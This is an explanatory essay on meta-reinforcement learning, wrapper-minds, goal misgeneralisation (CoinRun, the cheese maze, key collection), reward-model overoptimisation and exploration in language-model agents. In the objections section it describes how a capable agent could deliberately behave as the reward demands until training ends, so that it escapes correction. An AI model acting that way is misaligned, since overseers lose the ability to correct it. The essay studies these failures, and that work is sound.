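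An agent with memory would do even better, because it would try one lever and then the other and be certain of a score of 1 after two draws. The ReMax agent varies its choices at random because it has to settle on one policy before the first draw.

In a game, an agent usually can't go back and retry the same moment, so Nishimori and colleagues use a second network to estimate how well each action would turn out. They also allow M to be a fraction, and values of about 1.2 to 1.4 worked best. On four simplified Atari games, agents trained this way did better than agents trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm, even when PPO included a bonus for acting randomly.

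On Craftax, a larger game in which players explore, gather materials and survive, the agent trained on the new objective reached 11.87% of the maximum reward. PPO reached 11.85% with the bonus and 9.31% without it. The new objective can therefore replace the bonus in this game but hardly improves on it.

Nishimori and colleagues say the exploration they saw in these games looked more like random variation than a planned search for information. It came about because the designers changed how attempts counted towards the objective, while the rewards in the game stayed the same.

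### When exploring costs reward at first

Training can also teach an agent not to explore, even when exploring would raise the total it is supposed to maximise. Suppose an agent tests the unknown lever in the earlier example and then, on each later pull, picks the better lever with probability q. Over two pulls, its expected total is 0.6 + 0.5q, which exceeds the known lever's 1.0 only if q is above 0.8. An untrained agent picks at random, so q is 0.5 and testing the lever lowers its expected total to 0.85. With ten pulls, q still has to be above about 0.62 for testing to raise the total.

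Training then makes the agent less likely to test the lever. Since it no longer gets information about the lever, it can't practise using such information, and q stays low. Norman and Clune argue that this can happen whenever exploring means giving up immediate reward and pays off only if good exploitation reliably follows.

They tested the argument on machines whose first lever always pays 0.5. The other levers pay 0 on average, but some pay more than 0.5. In four of five training runs, RL² learned to pull the first lever every time, earning 50 in 100 pulls. When the researchers changed the first lever's payoff to 0, RL² learned to explore and did well, even though the change only reduced the rewards available.

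In another test, agents moved around a maze with three reward locations. Each location had a 30% chance of being worth 1 and was otherwise worth −1, and the agents couldn't see which was which. The first visit to a location therefore lost 0.4 on average, but an agent that found a good one could return to it in later episodes. In all five training runs, RL² and a more elaborate method called VariBAD learned to spin on the spot and avoid every location.

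Norman and Clune's remedy, First-Explore, trains two policies on the same reward. The exploit policy is trained to earn as much as possible in one episode, using what earlier exploration revealed. The explore policy receives credit only when the exploit policy then earns more than before, so it is not penalized for visiting a bad location. After training, the researchers test different numbers of exploratory episodes and keep the number that gives the highest total reward.

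| Test | First-Explore | RL² | Best of the other meta-trained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine with a safe lever | 127.7 | 56.1 | not reported |
| Dark rooms with hidden rewards and penalties | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Maze with three locations | 0.47 | 0 | 0.07 |

In the maze, even perfect exploration and exploitation would have earned at most 0.64.

First-Explore scored far better on the same total, so these failures came from the training process rather than the objective. Training had got stuck, much as the search for closeness to the exit gets stuck in a dead end. To avoid this, First-Explore's designers had to build in an exploration phase beforehand. Rentschler and Roberts's agent was less exposed to the problem because it learned from random actions, which don't become rarer when they seem unrewarding.

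First-Explore's explore policy doesn't avoid penalties, so a kitchen robot trying a new recipe might damage the kitchen or hurt someone. Norman and Clune suggest adding a penalty for unsafe exploration. The explore policy is also rewarded only for helping the next exploit episode, so training doesn't reward it for finding something that would merely make later exploration easier.

### Rewards that the agent never trained on

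A meta-trained agent may adapt quickly to a new maze but still fail if it is rewarded for something unfamiliar, such as staying away from the exit. Grigsby and colleagues built an agent called MetaBFM to handle both new environments and new rewards. It combines ordinary meta-reinforcement learning with training for many possible rewards at once.

The agent learns a list of features φ(s) that describe its situation s. It also learns how to act for many different lists of weights z, where the reward is approximately φ(s)·z. For example, if a simulated walker's only features were its speed and height, a reward for walking would put a positive weight on speed, and a reward for crouching would put a negative weight on height. When the agent is given a new reward, it finds the z that best fits the rewards it has received so far and acts as it learned to for that z.

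The experimenters can run the same trained agent in three modes. In reward-following mode it behaves like an ordinary meta-trained agent. In exploration mode it pursues an internal reward for situations that are new in the current series of episodes and for observations that help it identify its environment. In inference mode it pursues the z it has fitted to the rewards.

Grigsby and colleagues trained a simulated walker in 10,000 variations of its body and the ground, always rewarding it for walking forwards. When they then rewarded walking backwards, crouching or walking in a crouch, an ordinary meta-trained agent failed to adapt. MetaBFM in inference mode kept improving for many episodes, although it had trained with only two episodes per variation. Reward-following mode was clearly better for walking forwards.

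The modes also differed on tasks in which a robot arm manipulates objects on a table. In exploration mode, the gripper kept reaching new parts of the workspace from one episode to the next, while in reward-following mode it largely repeated its first attempt. On the 45 training tasks, reward-following mode did about as well as an ordinary meta-trained agent.

MetaBFM failed on five new manipulation tasks in both reward-following and inference modes. When the researchers instead rewarded the arm for reaching hidden targets chosen from positions it had visited while exploring, inference mode adapted across all 50 environments, while the other modes stayed near chance.

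The agent's ability to handle new rewards thus seems to depend on the behaviours it has already practised. The experimenters also choose the mode and supply the rewards, so MetaBFM can pursue different rewards but doesn't choose its own ends. Together with the earlier experiments, its results show that training on a fixed reward can produce exploration within a family of tasks supplied by the designers. They don't show that the agent will keep exploring usefully outside that family, or that it wants the reward.

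## Whether the trained learner adopts the goal it was trained on

Training on a fixed reward can make a maze agent good at exploring unfamiliar mazes. As with the red doors, this doesn't show whether the agent's goal is to reach exits, red things, or something different in each kind of maze, or whether it has a goal at all.

### Why expect one fixed goal?

nostalgebraist (2022), in *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, and in a question posted shortly before it on the forum LessWrong, challenges the common expectation that advanced AI systems will be wrapper-minds. Human abilities look like general tools. Someone who is good at arithmetic can use it to run a charity, cheat on taxes or plan a holiday, and no single goal has to be in charge for the arithmetic to work. People also change their goals, sometimes because another person talked them into it. If the one kind of general intelligence we know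 is like this, why assume that artificial ones will be different?

nostalgebraist accepts the familiar argument that a wrapper-mind would resist changes to its goal, but points out that this applies only to an agent that already has the wrapper, so it doesn't explain where the wrapper came from.

Another answer is that unstable goals tend to become stable. Suppose Alice turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice wants to protect the villagers and the werewolf wants to eat them, so each keeps undoing the other's work. Either could gain by taking permanent control, and both might gain by agreeing on a lasting compromise. If an agent's goals change over time, its earlier and later selves are in a similar position, and whichever self can make the goal permanent has a reason to do so.

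This answer works for Alice because her two selves care about the same villagers and each wants to control what happens after the next full moon. Someone who gives up chess for gardening has no such conflict, and she may never have cared whether she would still be playing chess in ten years. The answer also gives no reason to expect that the winning goal will be the one used in training.

nostalgebraist has a further objection, which is that an optimiser with nothing to check it will over-optimise a flawed measure. Suppose a school wants educated children and measures test scores. At first, raising the scores also improves the education, but eventually the school is drilling children on past papers and has stopped teaching anything else. A head teacher who cares about education can notice this and drop the measure, whereas a wrapper-mind with test scores as its goal would carry on. This is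 a good reason not to build a wrapper-mind, and perhaps a reason for an agent that is unsure of its own goals not to become one. It is weaker as a prediction, because training might produce wrapper-minds even if they turn out badly.

### The argument from varied environments

In *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, Thane Ruthenis tries to explain where the wrapper would come from. His argument is about systems that a process such as gradient descent or natural selection builds through many small corrections, all made according to a standard R. He doesn't claim that every intelligent mind tends to have a wrapper.

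1. Each correction makes later ones smaller on average, so the process moves towards agents that need little correction.
2. Simple rules of thumb are fast and often good enough. But if the environments are varied enough, no limited memory can hold a rule for each of them, and the agent needs machinery that generates new rules as it goes along.
3. If the machinery generates rules that serve something other than R, then in some environment the agent will score badly and the process will correct it. Training therefore favours machinery aimed at R.
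4. In some environments the agent has barely enough resources to succeed. Anything it spends on other aims makes it fail, so training gradually removes those aims.

The result would be an agent that pursues R and nothing else. Ruthenis expects real training to move in this direction without necessarily getting there, and he thinks humans are a case where the process stopped partway. He clarifies in the comments that if the rewards in a racing game are built around winning the race, he expects the agent to want to win races, not to obsess over the reward number itself.

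Hubinger and colleagues had already put the second step into mathematical form. Suppose training has P units of optimisation to spend on N kinds of maze. It can spend x of them on improving a general search procedure inside the agent, and share the rest among the kinds of maze to tune the agent to each. The optimisation that benefits each kind is then

(P − x)/N + f(x),

where f(x) is what the search procedure contributes. Take P = 100 and, just for illustration, f(x) = √x. With two kinds of maze, the best x is 1, so nearly everything goes into special tuning. With ten kinds the best x is 25, and with twenty it is 100. Tuning an agent to one kind of maze helps only there, while a better search procedure helps everywhere.

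The formula supports the claim that variety favours general machinery, but it contains no term for the machinery's goal. Hubinger and colleagues devote much of their paper to the possibility that a learned search procedure will have the wrong objective. The third step therefore needs a separate argument, and most of the comments on Ruthenis's post are about that step.

### Objections to the argument

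One commenter separates how an agent makes decisions from what those decisions are aimed at. Even if training always produced wrapper-minds, their goals might only correlate with R. An agent could also do well at R without being a wrapper-mind.

Suppose an agent has played thousands of video games and now wins at unfamiliar ones. Ruthenis imagines that it studies the new game and produces a suitable goal for it, such as capturing a flag. He thinks a mechanism that does this reliably must contain some general idea of winning. The commenter thinks the agent may only recognise familiar features. If everybody has a gun and wears red or blue, it shoots at the other colour because this worked in similar games. If winning this game means standing still for thirty seconds, any agent will have to discover that by trial and error, and having "win" as its goal won't help it guess.

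Both designs would choose the same actions in familiar games, but they could act differently in a truly new situation. If both agents were told that entering a code would let them win every future game, the agent whose goal is winning would enter it. The other agent might not, because its goals are flags in some games and high scores in others, rather than winning itself.

Another objection is that agents influence their own training, as the shopping assistant did by never looking beyond Amazon. Training can correct an agent only for what it does. Suppose engineers started rewarding an expert chess program only for marching its king into the enemy pawns. The program never makes such moves, so it would never receive the reward, and the new reward would have no effect on it.

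An agent can therefore escape correction by becoming good at R or by no longer trying new things. It could do this by accident, like the shopping assistant. A much more capable agent might do it on purpose, by working out what R rewards and behaving accordingly until training ends. More varied training would teach such an agent more about R, but that knowledge wouldn't make it want what R rewards.

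Ruthenis replies that training won't produce a very capable agent unless the agent is curious enough to find unusual strategies, and that an agent this curious would usually return to options it had neglected. He also thinks an agent would train for a long time before it could deliberately resist correction. These points about capability are reasonable, but an agent has reason to be curious whatever its goal, as the lever problems showed, so we can't infer from its curiosity which goal training has given it.

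The commenter also suspects that the argument is circular. Whenever training produces an agent with some other goal, Ruthenis can say that the environments weren't varied enough or that training didn't select hard enough for R. If "hard enough" means "hard enough to produce an agent that wants R", no result could count against the argument. Ruthenis responds by no longer appealing to an ideal training process and relying more on the need for machinery that generates new rules. He also agrees that training would aim this machinery imperfectly, at a proxy for R.

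A claim that can be tested remains, which is that the learned goal gets closer to the intended one as training becomes more varied.

### Evolution as an outer loop

Natural selection is the only process known to have produced general intelligence, so both sides appeal to it. It works as an outer loop with a standard that hardly changes, which biologists call inclusive genetic fitness. Genes become more common if they cause their carriers, or their carriers' relatives, to leave more copies of them. The inner loop is the learning an animal does during its life.

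The animals pursue food, warmth, safety, sex and the welfare of their young, depending on the circumstances, rather than fitness itself. In the past, these things generally led to more descendants. When contraception separated sex from reproduction, people went on wanting sex. Few men compete to donate sperm, though it is an easy way to have many genetic children.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest a reason why evolution would produce brains that pursue proxies for genetic fitness. A baby that wanted only to spread its genes would need to know a good deal of biology to work out that stubbing its toe is bad for that goal, whereas a baby that dislikes pain can start learning immediately. Evolution also had no simple way to give a brain the goal of fitness, because nobody had the concept until recently and genes can't refer to ideas that a brain has yet to learn.

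The proxies have still worked well by evolution's standard, since humans are among the most successful large animals in history and most people love their children. But adoptive parents love their children too, so they care about something other than copies of their genes.

Human planning is the part of the comparison most relevant to Ruthenis's third step. This ability developed entirely under natural selection, so by his argument it should have ended up directed at fitness. Instead, people can plan for almost any purpose, including keeping a vow of celibacy. A mutation that tied all planning to fitness might have spread if it had appeared, but it may be that no small genetic change could have done this.

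Evolution is a single case, and it differs from training a network. Evolution selects genomes, which contain far too little information to specify everything a brain will learn, whereas gradient descent adjusts the network's connections directly. Engineers can also choose the training environments and inspect the trained network. These differences might let them do better than evolution at instilling a goal. Still, evolution shows that an outer loop with a fixed objective can produce flexible learners that pursue other goals.

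### Goal misgeneralisation in experiments

In goal misgeneralisation, a trained system in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one its reward was meant to teach. The best-known demonstrations come from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). In the platform game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin, which is its only source of reward. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels with the coin always at the far right end, and then put the coin in random places.

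In the new situation, the agents still used their skills to avoid the obstacles, but they usually ran past the coin to the end of the level instead of pursuing the intended goal.

Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in other games:

| Rewarded for | Regularity in training | Change in the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting a coin | Coin at the far right | Coin anywhere | Ran to the right-hand end |
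| Reaching cheese in a maze | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Opening chests with keys | More chests than keys | More keys than chests | Collected more keys than it could use |

A key is useful only for opening a chest, so collecting keys should be an instrumental goal. But keys were scarce during training, so an agent that collected every key earned as much reward as one that wanted keys only to open chests. The agent ended up collecting keys as if they were valuable in themselves.

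Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) give a similar example in *Goal Misgeneralization*. An agent in a small grid world earns reward for collecting apples and loses it when monsters attack. It can pick up shields, which destroy the monsters, and once the monsters are gone it should collect only apples. Agents trained in 25-step episodes rarely experienced a world without monsters. In 200-step episodes, they kept collecting shields even after these had become useless. Agents trained in the longer episodes didn't have this problem.

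The study also describes an agent that learned to follow a partner. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes, gaining reward for each correct visit and losing some for each wrong one. In training, it was accompanied by an expert that always knew the order, so following the expert worked very well. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed this partner and repeatedly lost reward, even though it could observe the rewards.

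This agent could find its way around worlds it had never seen and pick up a new route from a partner within a single episode. But it used this flexibility to follow the partner, and kept following even when it lost reward. Grigsby and colleagues' ordinary meta-trained walker had a related limitation, in that it couldn't adapt to a reward for walking backwards.

It is less clear that these agents had goals. In CoinRun, the end of the level is always on the right, so the coin test can't distinguish an agent that wants to reach the end from one that habitually moves right. Langosco and colleagues try to exclude mere habits from their definition of goal misgeneralisation by requiring that the agent's behaviour be easier to explain as the pursuit of some goal than as the output of a fixed mechanism. As with other measures of goal-directedness, whether an agent meets this requirement depends on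 which goals and mechanisms the researcher compares.

### How much variety is enough

The CoinRun agents trained on 100,000 different levels and still learned the wrong goal. The levels differed in their platforms and monsters but never in where the coin was relative to the end, so the agents had no reason to prefer reaching the coin to reaching the end. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in only 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it. Ruthenis is therefore partly right about varied training, but the training has to include situations where the intended goal and the alternatives lead to different behavior, and the designers have to know which alternatives to consider.

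Suppose the exit and the only red object are in the same place in 99 mazes out of 100, and far apart in the other one. An agent whose goal is the exit scores 1 in every maze, and an agent whose goal is the red object averages 0.99. Training can favor the first agent only through this difference of 0.01 per maze, which other mistakes can easily hide. If the exit and the red object were apart in only one maze out of 10,000, the difference would be 0.0001.

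*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training objective that doesn't average away the rare maze. Regret is the difference between the best possible score in an environment and the score the agent gets. Standard training maximises

E over mazes M of [score of π in M],

while the alternative chooses the policy π that minimises

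max over mazes M of [best possible score in M − score of π in M].

The agent that wants red things has an average regret of 0.01, but its maximum regret is 1. If training stops once the agent is within 0.02 of the best achievable value, standard training may produce this agent, but training that minimizes maximum regret can't. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

They also ran experiments in randomly generated grid worlds, including some based on the cheese and key tasks. Ordinary training on random levels produced agents with the wrong goal when levels that could reveal the error were rare. Methods that search for levels where the agent has high regret were more resistant to this because they trained the agent on those levels more often, but they didn't always find the policy required by the theory. Neither approach can correct a wrong goal if no available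 level distinguishes it from the intended one.

These results make Ruthenis's argument more plausible than the original CoinRun result might suggest. Designers can bring the learned goal closer to the intended one, sometimes with a modest change to the training data. But his argument also depends on training supplying enough of the right situations without anyone identifying them, and the experiments give little support for that.

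### What is inside the trained network

A behavioural test can show that an agent went to the corner, but not how it decided to go there. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a network from the cheese experiments that had been trained with the cheese always near the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the layout of the maze.

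The researchers found eleven channels in the network that tracked where the cheese was. They could partly control where the agent went by editing the activity in these channels. They concluded that the network pursued several goals depending on the context. This is closer to nostalgebraist's initial picture of human motives than to a wrapper-mind with the wrong goal. But the network is small and was trained on one kind of task, and Ruthenis expects collections of context-dependent goals early in development.

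There is also evidence that networks can learn to plan, which Hubinger and colleagues' concept of a learned optimiser requires. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The agent had no built-in planning procedure or model of the game. They trained simple probes to predict, from the agent's internal activity, which way it would later move through each square and push each box.

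The probes showed plans forming before the agent acted on them. When the researchers altered the activity to represent a different plan, the agent tended to follow that plan, so the representations influenced its actions. The agent also played better when given extra computing steps before moving, and this benefit appeared at about the same point in training as the plans.

A fixed reward can therefore train a network that searches for plans and selects among them. Every puzzle in the game has the same objective, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the agent would plan for something else if the boxes and marked squares were no longer paired. A planner also doesn't have to be a wrapper-mind, since a person can plan a route to work and a dinner party without both serving a single goal.

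### Learnt reward models

Instead of relying on training to instil a goal, a designer could try to write a fixed utility function directly into the agent. This is easy in chess, where the rules define exactly what counts as a win, but much harder for an agent that makes paperclips in the real world.

If the function scores the agent's camera images, paperclips stop counting when the agent looks away, so it may do best by staring at the ones it has. New or broken cameras could also change the score without changing the number of paperclips. If the function instead scores the agent's internal model of the world, it can count paperclips that are out of sight. But the agent will revise that model as it learns, and a formula that refers to particular parts of the model may stop making sense. To prevent this, the designer would have to know in advance how a far more knowledgeable agent will represent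 the world.

A practical alternative is to train a second network, called a learnt reward model, on scored examples of outcomes so that it can estimate the score of a new one. An agent that plans needs something like this anyway, because it has to evaluate possible futures before it receives any reward for them.

A learnt model will have errors, and an agent that searches for high-scoring plans tends to find them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how this happens in language models. They used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its ratings. They then selected a language model's answers according to the smaller models, and checked how the large one rated them. As the selection became stronger, the true rating first rose and then fell. When they selected the best of several answers,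 the change in the true rating followed

R(d) = d(α − βd).

Here d is the square root of a statistical distance and measures how far the selected answers have moved from the original model's usual ones, while α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the rating improves until d reaches 5. When d reaches 10, the answers are no better than at the start, although the smaller model still scores them more highly than before. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. This is the over-optimisation of a flawed measure that nostalgebraist describes, in a setting where the researchers could compare the measure with what it stood for.

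Some conclude that advanced agents won't be wrapper-minds, because experience will shape their reward models. People could correct a model's misunderstanding by supplying better examples, but odd experiences could make the model drift. An agent that kept exploiting random errors in its model might behave incoherently and not pursue any goal very effectively.

A designer can freeze a reward model after training it, after which it is as fixed as a formula. An agent can also learn what its goal involves without changing the goal. Suppose it starts out wanting "the things that people call paperclips" and has to learn which things those are. Its estimates of which objects count will change, but the rule it is trying to satisfy stays the same. Learnt reward models are incompatible with a fixed goal only if learning can change what the agent is trying to satisfy. How these models generalise has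 more bearing on whether the goal is the intended one than on whether it is fixed.

### Flexible learners with other goals

The partner-following agent comes closest to combining a flexible learner with a stable goal that its designers didn't intend. It adapted to new worlds and routes, and kept following its partner even when doing so reduced its reward. This stability is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers had stopped updating the agent's parameters, so outer-loop learning couldn't correct the habit. We don't know how long the habit would have lasted if training had continued with bad partners.

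People are far more flexible than any of these agents, and they often hold goals for decades that differ from the goal of the process that produced them. They also have many goals and revise some of them. So the evidence counts against the view that a learner trained under a fixed objective must either adopt that objective or lack stable goals, but it gives much less support to the idea that such training tends to produce a wrapper-mind. The cheese network had different goals in different mazes, and nobody has shown that more capable training would have merged them into one.

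## Exploration and goal pursuit in language-model agents

Language models adapt to a much wider range of tasks than the cheese network, which learned one kind of maze. Developers now run them as agents that browse websites, play games and trade on simulated markets. Researchers can use these agents to test whether training on a fixed reward preserves the flexibility a model already has, and how steadily the resulting agent pursues an assigned goal.

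### In-context learning

A language model first learns to predict text one token at a time. Gradient descent adjusts its parameters to reduce

−Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the t-th token of a document, over an enormous collection of documents. The developers can then freeze the parameters, and the model will still learn. Suppose a user lists six animals and puts an invented word after each, "blick" for those that fly and "dax" for those that don't. If the user then writes "owl", a capable model will probably continue with "blick". It has picked up two new words from six examples, and its parameters are the same as before. Researchers call this in-context learning.

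Training a language model to predict text counts as meta-learning because it has the same two loops as the maze agent's training. The outer loop is gradient descent over the whole collection of documents, and the inner loop is what the model does within one document, which is like a new maze. A chess column and a court transcript have different names and conventions, and a model that works these out from the first page will predict the second page better. As with Ortega and colleagues' coins, good prediction requires weighing the possible kinds of document by how well they fit the text so far.

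But a text predictor can't choose what it reads next, so it never has to give anything up to get information. Its training produces an inner loop that learns from whatever text it is given, with no pressure to seek out information. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang et al., 2025) cites earlier work finding that language-model agents don't explore reliably without a lot of help. Developers who want an agent therefore usually add a reward.

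### Whether rewards for correct answers narrow the search

In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answer. The model writes several answers to each problem, the checker scores each one 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, and training makes the correct answers more likely. The scoring rule never changes. This kind of training was used to build the "reasoning" models that began with OpenAI's o1.

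Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether it teaches a model to solve new problems, or only to find more quickly the solutions it could already produce. They gave models k attempts at each problem, before and after training, and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

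1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 1%. Its average chance of solving a problem at least once is 5.5% with one attempt and about 96% with 256. Suppose training then raises its success rate to 90% on A and lowers it to zero on B. The average with one attempt rises to 45%, but with 256 attempts it falls to 50%, because the model no longer solves B.

Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by a 7-billion-parameter model they trained on 2,000 mathematics problems.

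| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The same pattern appeared in larger models, in programming and in problems with pictures. On a set of 30 competition problems, the original model solved 23 when it had many attempts, while the trained version solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. On about 50 programming problems, the original solved 23 and the trained version solved 20, only one of which the original had missed.

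Lucky guesses don't explain much of this. The researchers read the successful answers to the hardest school problems each model could solve and found sound reasoning for 24 of 25 problems from the original model and 23 of 25 from the trained one. Making the trained model's choices more random also didn't restore its ability to solve the lost problems.

The narrowing is less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. In a comparison of six training algorithms, models trained with three of them did at least as well as the original model on new problems with 256 attempts, and on an easier set all six did slightly better. The claim that the original model already contained all the trained model's reasoning also depends partly on a test with two problems. A correct answer among 256 is of little use to someone who can't tell which one it is, so for that person, raising first-attempt accuracy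 from 10% to 28% is a large improvement.

Even so, we should expect this reward to cause some narrowing. The score depends on one attempt at a time, so the model gains nothing by keeping a second approach available. As in Nishimori and colleagues' lever example, varying choices helps only when the best of several attempts counts.

### Replies to the narrowing result

One reply is that the training was too short or badly organised. GRPO, a common training algorithm, compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem, so if every answer fails, the model learns nothing from that problem. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and gets eight attempts per training step, the chance of at least one success in a step is 0.08%. If practice on easier problems first raises its success rate to 1%, that chance becomes 7.7%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize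 Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model*, a preprint of June 2026, defends this reply.

More training on the same problems doesn't seem to be enough by itself, since the model's coverage in the table keeps shrinking up to step 450. When Yue and colleagues raised the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32, the trained model solved slightly more problems when tested with 128 attempts, though the original model still overtook it. They leave open whether training on a much larger scale would reverse the result. AlphaGo's successors did keep finding new strategies under a fixed reward, but a game of Go offers far fewer possible moves than a page of text. A language model starts from habits learned from people's writing, and most answers that depart from them are nonsense and earn no reward.

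Another response to the narrowing is to reward a model for solving a problem at least once in several attempts. With eight attempts, raising the model's success rate per attempt from 5% to 6% adds more than five percentage points to its chance of solving the problem at least once, while raising it from 90% to 91% adds almost nothing. With one attempt, both improvements add one point. Rewarding success over several attempts therefore shifts training towards problems the model rarely solves. This reward is still a fixed objective, so if it reduces the narrowing, having a fixed objective did not cause the narrowing.

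### Training on a series of attempts

A model that makes its eight attempts separately can't learn from its failures. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues propose LaMer, a method that applies the meta-training objective described earlier to a language model. The model attempts the same task up to three times in a row. After a failed attempt, it writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to try next. The record of that attempt and the reflection stay in its context for the next one, and its parameters don't change until the series is over.

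An action's credit is the reward that follows it in the same attempt plus a share of the reward in later ones:

Gₙ = gₙ + γgₙ₊₁ + γ²gₙ₊₂ + …,

where gₙ is the reward in attempt n after the action, the later terms are the total rewards of later attempts, and γ is normally 0.6. Suppose success is worth 1 and we ignore discounting within an attempt. If the model fails at first and then succeeds on its second attempt, its actions in the first attempt get a credit of 0.6. If it succeeds only on the third, they get 0.36. The model also learns to write better reflections, because each one gets credit for the next attempt.

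The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on three tasks: Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle; Minesweeper, where the agent clears a board without hitting hidden mines; and Webshop, where it looks for a product that fits a description. They compared LaMer with ordinary reinforcement learning that used the same number of attempts in training. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within one and three attempts.

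| Task | Untrained, 1 / 3 | Best ordinary training, 1 / 3 | LaMer, 1 / 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 6.8 / 12.9 | 41.6 / 44.1 | 42.4 / 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 4.5 / 8.6 | 52.0 / 55.1 | 44.1 / 74.4 |
| Webshop | 1.4 / 2.3 | 73.4 / 75.2 | 67.8 / 89.1 |

The agent with ordinary training gained almost nothing from its second and third attempts. On Minesweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse on the first attempt and much better by the third, as we would expect from an agent that gives up some early success to gather information. The untrained model's attempts varied most. Ordinary training reduced this variety sharply, and LaMer kept more of it.

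Some of this improvement probably comes from correcting bad plans rather than from exploration in the sense of finding hidden information, since a Sokoban player can see the whole board from the start. The reflections mattered most on this task. The agent solved 56.4% of the puzzles in three tries with only the reflections in its context, but 34.8% with only the record of earlier attempts, which was fewer than the agent with ordinary training solved.

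LaMer's advantage carried over to tasks the agents hadn't practised. In a simulated household, the researchers trained agents on chores such as cleaning or heating an object, then tested them on cooling an object and on finding and placing two objects. Agents trained with LaMer succeeded 81.0% of the time on the cooling task and 50.2% on the two-object task, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for agents trained the ordinary way. However, the new tasks were still chores in the same household, and LaMer took about twice as long to train.

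In these tasks, the environment shows the agent whether it has succeeded. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar method where the agent gets no such feedback once training is over. The agent, MR-Search, answers factual questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia. It gives an answer, reflects on it, and searches again before giving another. During training, a checker scores every answer. After training, the agent has to judge for itself whether its first answer was good enough.

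Averaged over seven sets of questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with MR-Search gave exactly the right answer 46.0% of the time, compared with 42.1% for Search-R1, a similar agent that learned from single attempts. With a smaller model, MR-Search scored 41.4% and Search-R1 34.7%. These are relative gains of 9.2% and 19.3%, though a second comparison in the paper puts the larger Search-R1 at 43.5%, which would reduce the first gain to under 6%. Letting Search-R1 reflect and try again helped it only slightly, so the training made a difference beyond the extra attempts. When the researchers removed credit from later answers, MR-Search fell to 43.8%.

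They also tried scoring only the later answers, which let the agent use the early ones to gather information. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 43.2% on a set of harder questions that need long searches, but fell on all seven ordinary sets. Whether an agent benefits from more exploration depends on how much there is to find out, as with the free attempts in Beck and colleagues' formula.

### Games without instructions

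LaMer's agents knew the object of each game, but players of ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, have to work it out. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has several levels of increasing difficulty. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), agents are not given instructions or told the objective, and have to discover by acting what the controls do and which states are worth reaching.

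The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people playing for the first time. *Schema* (2026), which tests agents on these games, gives the formula. Level 1 is worth one point, level 2 two points, and so on. For each level it finishes, the agent gets that level's points multiplied by (h/a)², where h is the number of actions the human took and a is the number the agent took. Each wasted move therefore lowers the score, but thinking does not. A small bonus for beating the human number can make up for losses on other levels, but not for levels the agent never finishes. Suppose a game has three levels, and an agent matches the human on level 1, takes twice as many actions on level 2 and never finishes level 3. It earns 1 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.5 points out of 6, or 25%.

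People can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the best score at launch was 0.37%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. After a rescoring in April, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best early score, 0.50%. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) compares that score with the later results of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September.

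On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness (the software that connects a model to the game). With the standard harness, the model writes notes and chooses which to carry forward. The other harness uses tools from the model's developer to preserve the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condense the record when it gets too long. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness is for comparing models under equal conditions, and the other shows what a model can do with the memory its developer designed for it.

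OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why memory matters so much. In the official tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to figure out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% in OpenAI's own test. Rentschler and Roberts's much smaller agent similarly depended on its memory.

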